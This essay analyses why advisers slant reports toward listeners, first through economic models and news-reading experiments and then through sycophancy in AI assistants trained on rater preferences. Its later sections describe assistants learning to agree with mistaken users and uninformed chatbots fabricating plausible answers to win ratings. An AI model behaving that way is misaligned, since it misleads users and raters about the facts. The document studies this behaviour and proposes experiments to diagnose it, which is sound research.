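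Suppose everyone expects the new shops to earn $10 million, but the consultant's research suggests $20 million. If the two figures are equally reliable, his best guess is $15 million. His client will compare his figure with the accounts, and she knows that good consultants' research tends to be close to the truth. If she takes the figure he reports as his raw finding, he does best to claim that he found $15 million, because that is what he expects the shops to earn.

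A consultant who can only say yes or no must either report honestly or lie outright, and when feedback is certain, lying outright is too risky. On a continuous scale he can shade his report slightly toward what people expect, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is then impossible for almost any combination of prior and payoff. One exception is a subject on which nobody has a prior opinion, so there is nothing to lean toward. Another is research that is either exactly right or completely worthless, where any figure other than the one he found is sure to be wrong.

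The client allows for the shading. If she knew that he always moved halfway toward $10 million, she would read a report of $15 million as a finding of $20 million, which would give him a reason to shade it again. As a result, she can rely only on a cruder report. In *Professional Advice* (2002), Ottaviani and Sørensen find in a closely related model that an expert can credibly convey which way his evidence points but not how strongly. The chief executive might learn that the shops will do better than people expect, but not whether to open twenty or sixty.

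A strong prior can prevent an expert from credibly communicating anything. In the simplest model, with two states and two signals, this happens when the evaluator's prior is higher than the expert's average accuracy. If a client is 95 percent sure the answer is yes, a consultant who is right 90 percent of the time will say yes whatever he finds, because yes is still more likely to be right even after a contrary finding.

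*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory test in which people were more truthful when the answer was more uncertain. The theory predicts this, but some other results did not fit it.

Feedback is therefore a weaker safeguard than the 38 percent threshold suggests. It can stop a consultant from reporting a no as a yes, but he may still understate how far his evidence departs from what his client expects.

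### Contradicting the listener to look able

The wish to look competent can also push a speaker away from the listener's opinion. Suppose the chief executive is 85 percent sure her plan is good, normal consultants are right 80 percent of the time, and the best are right 95 percent of the time. Each consultant knows which kind he is. If a normal consultant's research suggests the plan is bad, he should still think it is probably good (about 59 percent likely), while one of the best should think it is probably bad. If everyone reports his best guess, normal consultants always say yes and only the best say no. A no therefore shows that a consultant is one of the best, even if the shops go on to make money, because the best are sometimes wrong too.

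Normal consultants will want to copy the best ones. In the most informative equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe for this case, the best consultants report their findings. When the client leans toward yes, a normal consultant whose finding points to no sometimes says no, although he still thinks yes is more likely. He is slanting his report away from her prior, so she can't assume that a consultant who contradicts her is giving his honest opinion.

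The direction of slant depends partly on what the listener takes a report to mean. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, if she thinks the speaker is reporting his raw evidence, he shades his report toward her prior, though in some cases an abler speaker does this less. If she thinks he is reporting his considered judgment, he exaggerates. Able people trust their own evidence more, so their judgments tend to be further from what everyone expected, and a speaker can look able by overstating how far his own judgment is from those expectations. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the same incentive drives the expert's behavior in a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole, in which he makes the decision himself and the evaluator never learns whether it was right.

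It also matters whether speakers know how good they are. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, find that managers with no private knowledge of their own ability follow the herd, while those with enough of it go against the herd too often. Gentzkow and Shapiro's normal speaker knows his own type and still conforms, so self-knowledge isn't enough to make a speaker contrarian. In their model, the listener's prior is weaker than the speaker's evidence, and she expects an honest no from normal speakers fairly often, so a no doesn't impress her much.

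*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) extends the idea to decision makers who can consult advisers. Those who care about their reputations contradict both the prior and their advisers' recommendations too often, and some refuse to consult anyone even when the advice is free.

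## How to tell the two mechanisms apart

People tend to choose sources that agree with them, but both accounts predict this, so more evidence of it doesn't help much to tell them apart. Chopra and colleagues discuss studies that follow an audience while an outlet's politics change. People who drop the outlet may do so because they enjoy it less or because they trust it less, and the outlet may also change other things at the same time, such as how much entertainment it offers.

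Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, shows that the problem is quite general. Suppose one chief executive has seen evidence that justifies 50 percent confidence in her plan, but hope raises her confidence to 70. Another has no such hope and has seen evidence that justifies 70. If a consultant who is right 80 percent of the time tells each that her plan won't work, both will drop to 37 percent, and they will keep agreeing whatever they hear next. In a natural model of how hopes affect beliefs, Little finds that for every hopeful person, someone without such hopes could hold the same beliefs by reasoning perfectly from a different prior. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans react to the same news therefore can't show that either group is engaging in wishful thinking.

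### Five tests

A researcher can get further by changing something that matters under one account but not the other. The standard models of catering and conforming predict different responses to five such changes:

| Change | Speaker who caters | Speaker who conforms |
|---|---|---|
| Later feedback becomes likelier | Slants as much as before | Slants less |
| The listener learns the speaker's quality for certain | Slants as much as before | Has no more reason to slant |
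| Independent rivals appear | Slants as much as before, or more | Slants less, if the rivals report later and know more |
| The speaker's own information improves | Closes the same fraction of the gap between his evidence and her belief | Slants less |
| The listener believes one thing and hopes for another | Slants toward whichever she enjoys hearing | Slants toward what she believes |

Feedback is probably the most useful of these because the catering formula doesn't include it, but it can mislead in both directions. Suppose a survey shows the townspeople that burglary was flat, and they now expect a rise of 4 percent next year instead of 8. If the police figures are flat again, a newspaper that closes a quarter of the gap between those figures and its readers' belief will cut its slant from 2 percentage points to 1, even though its readers enjoy agreement as much as before. A researcher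 can avoid this problem by announcing the survey in advance and measuring the slant before the results come out, when the newspaper already has reason to protect its reputation but its readers' beliefs haven't changed.

A fall in slant after feedback is good evidence of conforming, but slant that persists is only weak evidence of catering, because speakers who want to appear competent can also misreport when the evaluator learns the truth. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, experts shade their reports when evidence comes in degrees, even though the evaluator always learns the truth. Meloso and colleagues also found widespread misreporting in a laboratory experiment where evaluators saw the true outcome, even when honesty could have been an equilibrium.

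Telling the listener how good the speaker is should stop him from conforming, because he no longer needs to prove his ability, but only if she becomes certain of it. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model without feedback, a diploma that made her 90 percent sure he was first-rate, up from 50 percent, would leave his slant unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that he was catering. With some feedback, the diploma would have more effect, because the chance of her seeing the accounts would need to be only about 12 percent to keep him honest, down from 38 percent. Even a certificate that made her certain may not stop him from conforming if he also wants to impress clients who haven't seen it.

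Competition should distinguish the two mechanisms sharply, because Mullainathan and Shleifer expect it to lower prices without reducing slant, and perhaps to increase slant. The type of rival matters, though, because consultants who all report at once would still conform, and a researcher could mistake this for catering. Measuring each outlet separately is also important. When two newspapers cater to a divided town, one may slant left and the other equally far right, so their average would show no slant.

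Improving the speaker's information also changes what an honest speaker would say, because someone with poor evidence should lean toward the prior. If everyone expects the new shops to earn $10 million and the consultant's research suggests $20 million, his honest best guess is $15 million when the research deserves the same weight as the prior, but $18 million when it deserves four times the weight. A researcher who looked only at the reports would see badly informed consultants staying closer to their clients' opinions and might mistake this for conforming, even if every consultant was honest. The researcher should compare each report with what an honest consultant would say on the same evidence.

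The last test in the table needs a listener who hopes for one outcome but expects another. Suppose the chief executive thinks her firm has a 70 percent chance of losing a lawsuit but hopes it will win. A lawyer who wants to look competent will lean toward predicting a loss, while one who wants to cheer her up will lean toward predicting a win. Undue optimism from the lawyer is therefore evidence against conforming.

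Undue pessimism is harder to interpret. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, whatever they hope. The townspeople have been saying for years that burglary is rising, so they like to read that it is, even though they don't want more burglaries. A chief executive with the same taste who has predicted that she will lose would rather hear that she will. So the test can separate conforming from catering to hopes, but not from catering to a taste for confirmation.

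### Two kinds of article in the Boston Herald

These tests all measure whether the speaker's behavior changes. Chopra and colleagues tested the listener instead, by changing what people thought of a real newspaper and seeing whether they still wanted to read it. Their experiments included over 7,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, about 5,000 of them in the two main experiments, which ran in late 2021.

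In the first of these, everyone read about a report from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for Congress. The CBO had estimated that a Democratic bill for a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs. The Boston Herald had published two articles that used the report, one giving only the job losses and the other giving both figures. Chopra and colleagues told half the voters about the one-sided article and the other half about the balanced one, without mentioning bias. They then offered everyone a free weekly newsletter with the Herald's top three articles on economic policy, and recorded who signed up.

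The other experiment used a Republican health care plan that would cut the deficit by over $100 billion and leave over 20 million more people uninsured. This time the one-sided article favored the Democrats by leaving out the deficit reduction. The two articles are slightly harder to compare because the one-sided article covered the Senate's version of the plan and the balanced one covered the House's.

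The Herald suited the purpose because few people had a firm opinion of it. Only about 3 percent of the voters had read it in the previous year. In a separate survey, 44 percent of people were unsure which way it leaned, compared with 8 percent for Fox News.

Here is how the one-sided articles changed voters' opinions of the newsletter's accuracy, in standard deviations, and the share who signed up, in percentage points:

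| Voters | Side the omission favored | Rated accuracy | Sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Republican | −0.90 | −8.6 |
| Biden | Democratic | −0.72 | −2.6 (not significant) |
| Trump | Democratic | −0.54 | −5.2 |
| Trump | Republican | −0.17 | +0.5 (not significant) |

Between 16 and 19 percent of people who heard about a balanced article signed up. Demand therefore fell by almost half among Biden voters (8.6 points) and by more than a quarter among Trump voters (5.2 points).

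Both groups thought the newsletter was less accurate after learning of an omission, whichever side it favored. If they cared only about accuracy, they should also have wanted the newsletter less in every case. Biden voters provide the better evidence that they cared about something else too. An omission favoring the left lowered their opinion of the newsletter's accuracy about four-fifths as much as one favoring the right, so one might expect it to have reduced sign-ups about four-fifths as much, or by roughly 7 points. Sign-ups fell by only 2.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

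The evidence from Trump voters is weaker. An omission in their favor hardly lowered their rating of the newsletter's accuracy, so a Trump voter who cared only about accuracy would have had little reason to lose interest. Gentzkow and Shapiro's account predicts this difference in how the two parties' voters judge accuracy. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a loss of 3 points. The 5.2-point drop is significant at the 5 percent level only after Chopra and colleagues adjust for voters' other characteristics.

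To compare the strength of the two motives, Chopra and colleagues fitted a simple model in which a voter signs up if

*ū + αs + βb + ε ≥ 0*

Here *s* is how accurate she thinks the newsletter is, *b* is how far she thinks it leans toward her own side, and *ε* is her individual taste. The weights *α* and *β* measure how much she cares about accuracy and agreement. Comparing subscribers with everyone else would give the wrong weights, because someone who likes the newsletter for another reason may also call it accurate. The model therefore uses only the differences in opinion that the randomly chosen articles produced. Among Biden voters, the right-wing omission greatly lowered both perceived accuracy and perceived agreement, while the left-wing omission lowered perceived accuracy and raised perceived agreement. Because the omissions changed the two opinions in different proportions, the model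 can use the sign-ups to estimate each weight separately.

The estimates are 0.24 for accuracy and 0.35 for agreement, so accuracy gets 41 percent of the total weight. A fall of one standard deviation in perceived accuracy would cancel out a rise of about 0.7 standard deviations in perceived agreement. But the true share for accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent, so the data are consistent with equal weights. The share may also vary considerably between people. Among Biden voters without a college degree, demand came almost entirely from a preference for agreement, while those with a degree seemed to care about both.

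Delegation, the wish for a like-minded editor to choose the most useful facts, could also explain the results. Chopra and colleagues tested this by asking a separate group of 388 voters why the Herald had reported as it did. Of those who heard about a one-sided article, 54 percent attributed it to political bias and only 2 percent suggested that the newspaper was choosing what its readers most needed to know. This helps distinguish the explanations, but people can only report motives that occur to them. Subscribers in the main experiments rarely said they had signed up because of the slant, even though it clearly affected who signed up.

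These voters knew both of the CBO's figures, so they could see what the one-sided article had left out. Ordinary readers usually can't, which is the only reason conforming can make a newspaper look competent. The near-equal weights describe what these voters wanted from a newsletter, and don't imply that each cause accounts for half of the slant in real newspapers.

### Trust in welcome news

Chopra and colleagues' model separates how accurate a reader thinks a source is from how much she enjoys being agreed with. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) finds that what people want to believe affects which sources they trust, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

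It is hard to show that a person's trust comes from hope rather than from her prior. Thaler solved this problem with an experiment. Participants answered factual questions on divisive subjects, such as the American murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each gave a number that she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then received a message that the right answer was higher or lower than her guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. She didn't know which source had sent it, so she had to estimate the chance that it was True News. A more accurate estimate gave her a better chance of winning a $10 bonus.

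Someone who reasons correctly learns nothing about the source from this message. She thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess, so True News and Fake News are each equally likely to send either message. In the consultant's case, a client who thought the plan had a 70 percent chance of success had good reason to trust the consultant less for saying no. Thaler's participants are like a client at 50 percent, who has no such reason, so if they trust one message more than the other, something else must explain it.

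Among the 987 people who passed the attention checks, those who preferred one party to the other rated messages favoring their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be from True News than messages against it. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics and larger for stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, were between the two. Participants also trusted false messages about politics 6 points more than true ones. People tend to err toward what they hope is true, so a true message often pushed them away from what they wanted to believe. A second experiment a year later gave the same main results.

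The method depends on people reporting their guesses correctly. If a participant actually believed there was a 54.5 percent chance that the truth lay on her party's side of her stated guess, perfect reasoning would produce a gap of 9 points, so a fairly small misstatement could explain the whole result. Thaler checked several ways this could have happened. Some people may have given the average of their beliefs instead of the midpoint. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the gap was about the same when a person's stated range of likely answers was symmetrical around the guess, in which case the average and the midpoint should roughly coincide. When participants could revise their guesses, they moved more readily toward their party's side, which they would have no reason to do if their first guesses had merely been meant to show support for it. Thaler could not entirely exclude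 the possibility that seeing the question again made people think harder, which brought them closer to their party's view.

### Paying people to seem truthful

If listeners trust welcome news more, a speaker who wants to be trusted has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. Thaler (2025) reports in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* that paying people to be rated as truthful made them less truthful.

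In the 2023 version of the paper, Thaler describes an experiment with 750 American social media users, half Democrats and half Republicans, including people who leaned toward either party. Half were receivers, who estimated the probability of each answer to questions such as whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher or lower rate of violent felonies than American citizens. The other half were senders, who learned the right answer and chose to send a true or a false message. They made a separate choice for each prior the receiver might hold, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Sometimes they also knew the receiver's party. Some senders had a better chance of a $100 bonus if the receiver rated their message as likely to be true, and others earned nothing from the rating.

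This experiment varies the receiver's party while holding her prior fixed, so it is a version of the test with a listener who believes one thing and hopes for another. Senders who earned nothing from the rating lied 21 percent of the time on political questions, and the receiver's party did not affect their lying. The incentive raised lying by 7.3 percentage points, or about a third. Senders with the incentive leaned toward the receiver's prior, as conforming predicts. But with the prior held fixed, they were also 7.1 points more likely to lie when the lie suited the receiver's party than when the truth did. Knowing that a receiver's party favored the false answer affected them about as much as a 29-point change in her prior.

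Receivers did not anticipate this. They knew how their sender earned money and had tried the sender's role in a practice round, yet rated messages from the two groups of senders as equally likely to be true.

Senders seem to have overestimated how partisan the receivers were. They expected a receiver with no opinion to rate messages 30 points higher if they favored her party. The actual gap was 11 points, and some of that came from receivers' prior beliefs. The direction of a speaker's slant is therefore evidence of what he thinks his listener will reward, which may differ from what the listener does reward.

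A third group of senders earned money for being rated more truthful than a rival over the whole experiment. This incentive had no significant effect on how often they lied, though the estimate is noisy. The comparison is a weak test of competition because the rivals gave receivers no feedback on whether a message was true.

Senders might still have used the receiver's party because they thought receivers expected to be misled against their own party's interests, and so would find a friendly message more honest. To address this possibility, Thaler ran another experiment in which a computer gave each receiver one true and one false message about whether her guess was too high or too low, and 500 senders only chose between the two. Some senders earned more if they picked the message she believed. They were 14.5 percentage points more likely to choose the false message when it suited her party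 than when the true one did. On every political question, more than half of the senders gave up part of their possible earnings to find out which party she supported.

### When hope affects the judgment of competence

Nobody in Thaler's experiments paid the senders for making receivers happy, and the receivers earned more by judging the messages correctly. A sender who lies to get a high rating for truthfulness is doing something close to conforming. Yet he leans toward what the receiver hopes as well as what she believes, as a speaker who caters to hopes would. The mechanisms have mixed, because hope has affected the listener's judgment of who is reliable. (Thaler's senders always knew the right answer, so receivers were judging their honesty rather than their ability. A receiver who can't tell whether a bad message comes from a liar or a fool will probably make the same mistake about both.)

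In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the furniture chain's consultant reports honestly to a client with a prior of 50 percent. A client with a prior of 70 percent who expects honesty would rate him 8.9 points higher for a yes, which tempts him to misreport. Suppose the client has a prior of 50 percent but very much wants the plan to succeed, and her hope creates the 9.1-point gap in trust that Thaler found. Trust in a message isn't quite the same as a rating of the consultant's ability, but if the two behaved alike, her hope would tempt him about as much as a 70 percent prior. He would then slant his advice even though she wants the truth and has no opinion about the answer.

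This consultant leans toward his client's hopes, which suggests catering, but he would stop if she were likely enough to see the shops' accounts in time, which suggests conforming. With these numbers, a chance of about 21 percent would be enough, as long as she read the accounts without bias. He would also stop if she accepted proof of his quality. Someone who leaned toward her hopes because she enjoyed good news would keep doing so in both cases, so it is best to combine the test of hopes with one of feedback or certification.

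Hope may also stop a listener from noticing that a speaker has left something out. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet ran an experiment in which receivers ought to have read senders' messages skeptically. When the messages were about the receivers themselves, they were less skeptical than on neutral subjects if skepticism would have led to an unwelcome conclusion, but no more skeptical if it would have led to a welcome one. A chief executive may likewise not want to wonder why the main text of a report has no profit forecast, even though she ought to.

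This mixture makes Chopra and colleagues' estimate harder to interpret. Their accuracy weight applies to how accurate people think the newsletter is, and Trump voters barely marked it down for an omission that Biden voters punished heavily. Attributing the effect of that leniency to a concern for accuracy is correct if Trump voters' priors made job losses seem the more important fact, but if they were lenient because they liked the conclusion, some of the effect is really wishful thinking. The sign-up data don't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require giving each voter news that was uninformative relative to her own prior, as Thaler did, and then seeing whether she subscribed.

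## How training by comparison turns both motives into one reward

Chopra and colleagues measured voters' opinions of both accuracy and agreement, so they could estimate how much voters cared about each. Training an AI assistant usually involves collecting only a rater's choice between two answers.

Suppose a user wrongly believes that furniture sales are rising in some country, and raters compare an answer that agrees with him and an answer that corrects him. In one group, the raters know he is wrong, but 60 percent choose the agreeable answer because it is kinder. In another group, 60 percent choose it because they think it is true. In the most common kind of reward model, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Both groups therefore produce the same gap:

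*ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41*

The idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyze then multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by *e* to the power of *β* times this gap, where *β* (beta) measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. An assistant that went along with half of such mistakes before this training would go along with 60 percent if *β* were 1 and 88 percent if *β* were 5. The kind raters and the mistaken raters would produce the same assistant. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) states more generally that preference labels show "which response is preferred but not why".

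To find out whether an assistant's sycophancy comes from catering or conforming, one therefore has to ask why its raters chose as they did.

### Model, rater, user and company

The furniture chain's consultant slanted his report because he wanted to be rehired, but an assistant can acquire the same habit without wanting anything. Suppose the chief executive hires twenty honest consultants, half of them optimists by temperament, and rehires only those who say yes. After a few years most of her consultants will be optimists, although none of them tried to please her. Similarly, when raters choose between answers, training makes the ways of answering they chose more common. A model can therefore behave as if it cared about its reputation without ever reasoning about what a rater will think of it.

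Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses the word "motivation" in a similar sense in an essay on what it calls the behavioral selection model. Saying that an AI has a motivation describes its behavior in a way that helps predict it, without making any claim about what is happening inside the AI. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that different motivations can produce nearly identical behavior in training and very different behavior afterward. For instance, one assistant might learn to agree with users, while another might learn to tell people who can't check an answer whatever they will believe. Raters who couldn't check would see no difference, but a user who could check would get a straight answer only from the second assistant.

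Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model an assistant that is rewarded only when its answer is labeled "preferred." It makes the crude assumption that the approval rates for agreeable and honest answers add up to 100 percent. Suppose users approve of 60 percent of agreeable answers and 70 percent of honest ones. An assistant that has always agreed sees 60 percent approval, infers that honesty would get only 40 percent, and keeps agreeing. By their formula, it would switch to honesty only if it was already honest more than a third of the time. This trap could arise with thumbs-up buttons, where users judge one answer at a time. If raters always compare an agreeable answer with an honest one, the two rates must add up to 100 percent, so the assumption is correct.

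Raters have their own incentives. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that time pressure leads them to judge by superficial features. Companies can check raters against each other, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this won't catch a bias they share from working under the same conditions. Such checks may even create a shared bias, because a rater who loses work for disagreeing with colleagues is in much the same position as Prendergast's employee, who gets paid for matching his boss.

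The user, who may or may not also be the rater, wants help with a problem and suffers if the answer is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three public datasets of people's choices and finds only a weak and uneven preference for agreement. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote on answers to their own questions. In a dataset from Anthropic, paid workers choose as if they had written the requests. The third dataset, Community Alignment, which its creators designed to study differences in values, contains choices by annotators from five countries.

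A speaker who conforms leans toward the beliefs of whoever is judging him. If a user wrongly claims that sales are rising, an answer that agrees will look incompetent to a rater who thinks they are falling. A rater will reward it only if she shares the user's mistake or sides with him for some other reason, such as kindness. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. Confirming this would not show which mechanism caused the increase, though, since people presumably also enjoy agreement more when the opinion is their own.

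The company decides whose choices count and by how much. It wants good answers, but it also wants users to come back, and what pleases them today may not be what serves them best. Shapira and colleagues mention reports that some models got worse because their training gave too much weight to short-term preferences. A company that trains on users' clicks could end up rewarding agreement even if its paid raters never favored it.

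Using an AI model as the rater doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* fitted a reward to the choices that Google's model Gemma made while following the principles Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted reward favored it.

### A rater and two chatbots

Raters who want only accuracy should be the most likely to keep an assistant honest. Hörner and Onuchic ask how well such a rater would identify which of two chatbots is informed. The uninformed chatbot has to make something up, and each chatbot gains only if the rater chooses it.

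Suppose she asks how much furniture sales changed last year, and every figure from a 10 percent fall to a 10 percent rise is equally likely. The informed chatbot has the right figure. She has a hunch that is off by up to 6 points in either direction, with every error equally likely. (Hörner and Onuchic use a scale from −1 to 1, on which this noise level, *ε*, is 0.6.) The chatbots answer at the same time, without access to her hunch, and she has to pick one.

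An answer more than 6 points from her hunch must be wrong, and any other is plausible. If the informed chatbot is honest, its answer is always plausible, so when she finds only one answer plausible she picks it and is right. When both are plausible, she may have no way to choose between them. If the uninformed chatbot's answers range as widely and evenly as the true figures do, each chatbot is equally likely to be the informed one. Such ties make up

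*ε − ε²/3 = 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48*

of all comparisons. She is right in the other 52 percent and in half of the ties, so she picks the informed chatbot 76 percent of the time.

This assumes that the uninformed chatbot will give the whole range of answers, but if she settles ties by tossing a coin, it will always say that sales didn't change. At best it can tie, because its rival's answer is always plausible, so it should give the answer she is most likely to find plausible, which is 0. She finds 0 plausible 58 percent of the time, but she finds 10 plausible only when her hunch is at least 4, which happens 30 percent of the time. The chatbot's choice of 0 is an example of the lean toward the listener's prior in Ottaviani and Sørensen's work.

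She can remove this incentive by favoring the less expected answer when both are plausible. ("Less expected" means further from 0, the middle of the range, rather than further from her hunch.) The table shows how often the uninformed chatbot would have to win its ties for every answer to be equally attractive:

| Uninformed chatbot's answer | Chance that she finds it plausible | Chance of winning if she tosses a coin | Share of ties it must win instead | Chance of winning then |
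|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| 5 or −5 | 50% | 25% | 48% | 24% |
| 10 or −10 | 30% | 15% | 80% | 24% |

The most extreme plausible answer must win 80 percent of its ties (*1 − ε/3*). The uninformed chatbot then gains nothing by favoring any particular answer, so it can spread its answers as widely as the true ones without losing anything. The rater also loses nothing from this way of breaking ties, because the two chatbots are equally credible in a tie.

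She does have to get the strength of this habit right. If she always chose the more extreme of two plausible answers, an uninformed chatbot would exaggerate, because it would never win by saying 0 but would win 30 percent of the time with any answer of at least 6 points in either direction.

The informed chatbot has no reason to lie when she follows the rule in the table. Its rival's answers have the same spread as the truth, so no false figure does better than another on average, and a false figure may be implausible. Hörner and Onuchic also prove that no other procedure, including a debate or a rule she announces in advance, would let her identify the informed chatbot more often. The uninformed chatbot can always claim to be informed and imitate the spread of true answers. Letting the second chatbot see the first one's answer makes her worse off if her hunch is fairly accurate (a noise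 level below 0.25).

The result depends on the rater making a choice. If she gave each chatbot a score equal to her confidence that it was informed, two plausible answers would have to get the same score, which has the same effect as tossing a coin. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* criticizes forced choices because they hide raters' uncertainty. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the choices a rater makes when she is uncertain keep the uninformed chatbot from leaning toward her prior. If she could declare a tie and give each answer half the credit, the chatbot would lean toward her prior again.

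### When sycophantic errors return

Even a rater who breaks ties in the best possible way will get some sycophantic errors if the example's tidy assumptions fail.

One such assumption is that every figure is equally likely. If small changes in sales are much more common than large ones, the uninformed chatbot stops giving the most extreme answers. For example, if the likelihood of each figure falls in a straight line from its peak at 0 to nothing at 10 percent in either direction, the uninformed chatbot never reports a change larger than about 8.7 percent. The distortion is mild, since the truth lies outside that range less than 2 percent of the time.

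Reputation has a larger effect. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a famous chatbot is the informed one and a 40 percent chance that its obscure rival is. When the famous chatbot is uninformed, it keeps its answers within 40/60 of the full range, or 6.7 points either side of 0. If she puts its chance of being informed at 80 percent, the limit is 2.5 points. It can be cautious because she tends to give it the benefit of the doubt. The obscure chatbot still uses the full range.

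The rater's knowledge may also have no sharp cutoff. If small errors in her hunch are more common than large ones, and no figure is impossible, the uninformed chatbot still gives every answer but favors those near the middle. The rater partly offsets this by favoring the more extreme answer, though she should choose the more moderate one when her hunch is close to 0. People's background knowledge is probably more like this than like a rule that excludes everything more than 6 points away, so one should expect some sycophantic errors even with well-chosen raters.

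Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing these predictions by changing the subject of the questions or what users know about a chatbot's identity and reputation. The chatbot's errors should move toward what users already expect when correct answers are tightly clustered, and when it has a strong reputation but lacks the information it needs. The reputation test looks especially useful for telling the two mechanisms apart, because a better reputation should make slant worse in Hörner and Onuchic's model but leaves it unchanged in the standard catering model. It also leaves slant unchanged in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model without feedback, unless it makes the listener certain.

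A researcher could also study the raters directly. Raters who know more should favor extreme answers more strongly in a tie. If a rater's hunch were never off by more than 3 points, the most extreme plausible answer should win 90 percent of its ties.

### How well the model fits

The available evidence suggests that raters do not have the tie-breaking habit that the model depends on. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied a dataset in which people had scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness scores, using two language models to measure how typical each answer's wording was. When two answers were equally correct by these scores, people tended to rate the more typically worded one as more helpful, and the effect was far too large to be due to chance with either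 language model.

An answer can state a surprising fact in ordinary words, so this is a slightly different question. But the psychological research that Zhang and colleagues cite suggests that people find text more believable when it is easy to read, and accept information less critically when it fits what they already think. AI judges are unlikely to correct for this. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes several studies in which they also preferred predictable or familiar text.

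A rater also seems unlikely to acquire the habit of favoring the less expected answer in a tie. She has no reason to prefer either chatbot in that case, so the habit doesn't improve her own choice. It helps only by changing how chatbots learn to behave, which a paid rater working through a list of comparisons has little reason to consider.

The model also assumes that exactly one chatbot is informed. In ordinary training, both answers may come from the same assistant, which either has the right source or doesn't. Two assistants from different companies may each have part of the evidence. Hörner and Onuchic can allow the informed chatbot to be unsure, as long as its rival has only a less precise version of the same information. If each chatbot has independent evidence, their proof that the better-informed one is honest no longer works.

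A thumbs-up button works differently because users judge one answer on its own. In a version of the model where the rater accepts or rejects a single chatbot, an uninformed chatbot can give extreme answers too often, because an extreme answer that turns out to be plausible is stronger evidence of knowledge.

Perhaps the biggest difference between this example and ordinary use is that the chatbots never see the rater's hunch. Users often state their opinions, and much of the research on sycophancy is about what happens when they do. If the rater began by saying she thought sales had risen 3 percent, the uninformed chatbot could always pick a figure she would find plausible, anywhere from −3 to 9 percent. The true figure would be equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so she could only guess which chatbot was informed, and her chance of picking it would fall from 76 percent to 50. The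 errors she rewarded would cluster around her own opinion.

### Raters who also enjoy agreement

In the original example, where the chatbots don't know the rater's hunch, 48 percent of comparisons are ties. The rater is exactly indifferent in all of them, so even a slight preference for agreement could decide every one.

How much damage a rater's slight taste for agreement would do depends on how suspicious she is. If uninformed chatbots learn to give middling answers, a middling answer becomes a sign of ignorance. A rater who understood this would weigh it against the pleasure of agreement, and her slight taste would skew the chatbots' answers only slightly. But the receivers in Thaler's experiment made no such allowance for senders who had a reason to flatter them.

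If she makes no allowance and gives every tie to the answer closer to her hunch, the uninformed chatbot again does best by always saying 0, as long as its rival is honest. She then picks the informed chatbot 71 percent of the time instead of 76.

A preference for agreement also gives the informed chatbot a reason to slant its answers, whereas in Hörner and Onuchic's model all the errors come from the uninformed one. If sales rose 4 percent and the uninformed chatbot says 0, an honest answer of 4 wins whenever her hunch is above 2, which happens 67 percent of the time. An answer of 2 wins whenever her hunch is above 1, which happens 75 percent of the time.

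A rater who cared only about accuracy could reward the same behavior. If small errors in her hunch are more common than large ones, she will judge the answer closer to it more likely to be correct, unless she accounts for how uninformed chatbots behave. By picking that answer, she would make the same choices as the rater who enjoys agreement, so both chatbots would have the same incentives to slant their answers.

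## Why people rate agreeable AI answers highly

### Showing raters the right answer

A rater who prefers an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one may enjoy the agreement or may believe the wrong answer is right. To find out which, researchers could collect factual questions on which the raters hold mistaken beliefs and write two answers to each, one correcting the mistake and one endorsing it. A random half of the raters would pick the answer they preferred. The other half would pick after seeing the verified answer and the evidence for it.

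Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 percent of unaided raters choose the wrong answer, but only 15 percent of raters who have seen the truth do. Raters who know an answer is wrong can't be choosing it for its accuracy, so 15 of the 40 percentage points come from taste. The other 25 disappear once raters know the truth, so they come from raters mistakenly inferring that the answer is right. An assistant that learned to be agreeable from these raters would be conforming to appear competent more than catering to their preferences.

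Some of the 15 points might not reflect taste. If a tenth of the raters click at random, they add 5 points to the wrong answer's share in both groups, leaving only 10 for taste. Researchers could measure careless clicking by including pairs in which the wrong answer also contradicts the rater, since she then has no reason to choose it. Other raters might not believe the verified answer, so researchers could ask them afterward which answer was true. Agreeable answers also tend to be warmer, and a rater who picks one may want kindness rather than agreement. Researchers could rule this out by writing a warm and a plain version of each answer.

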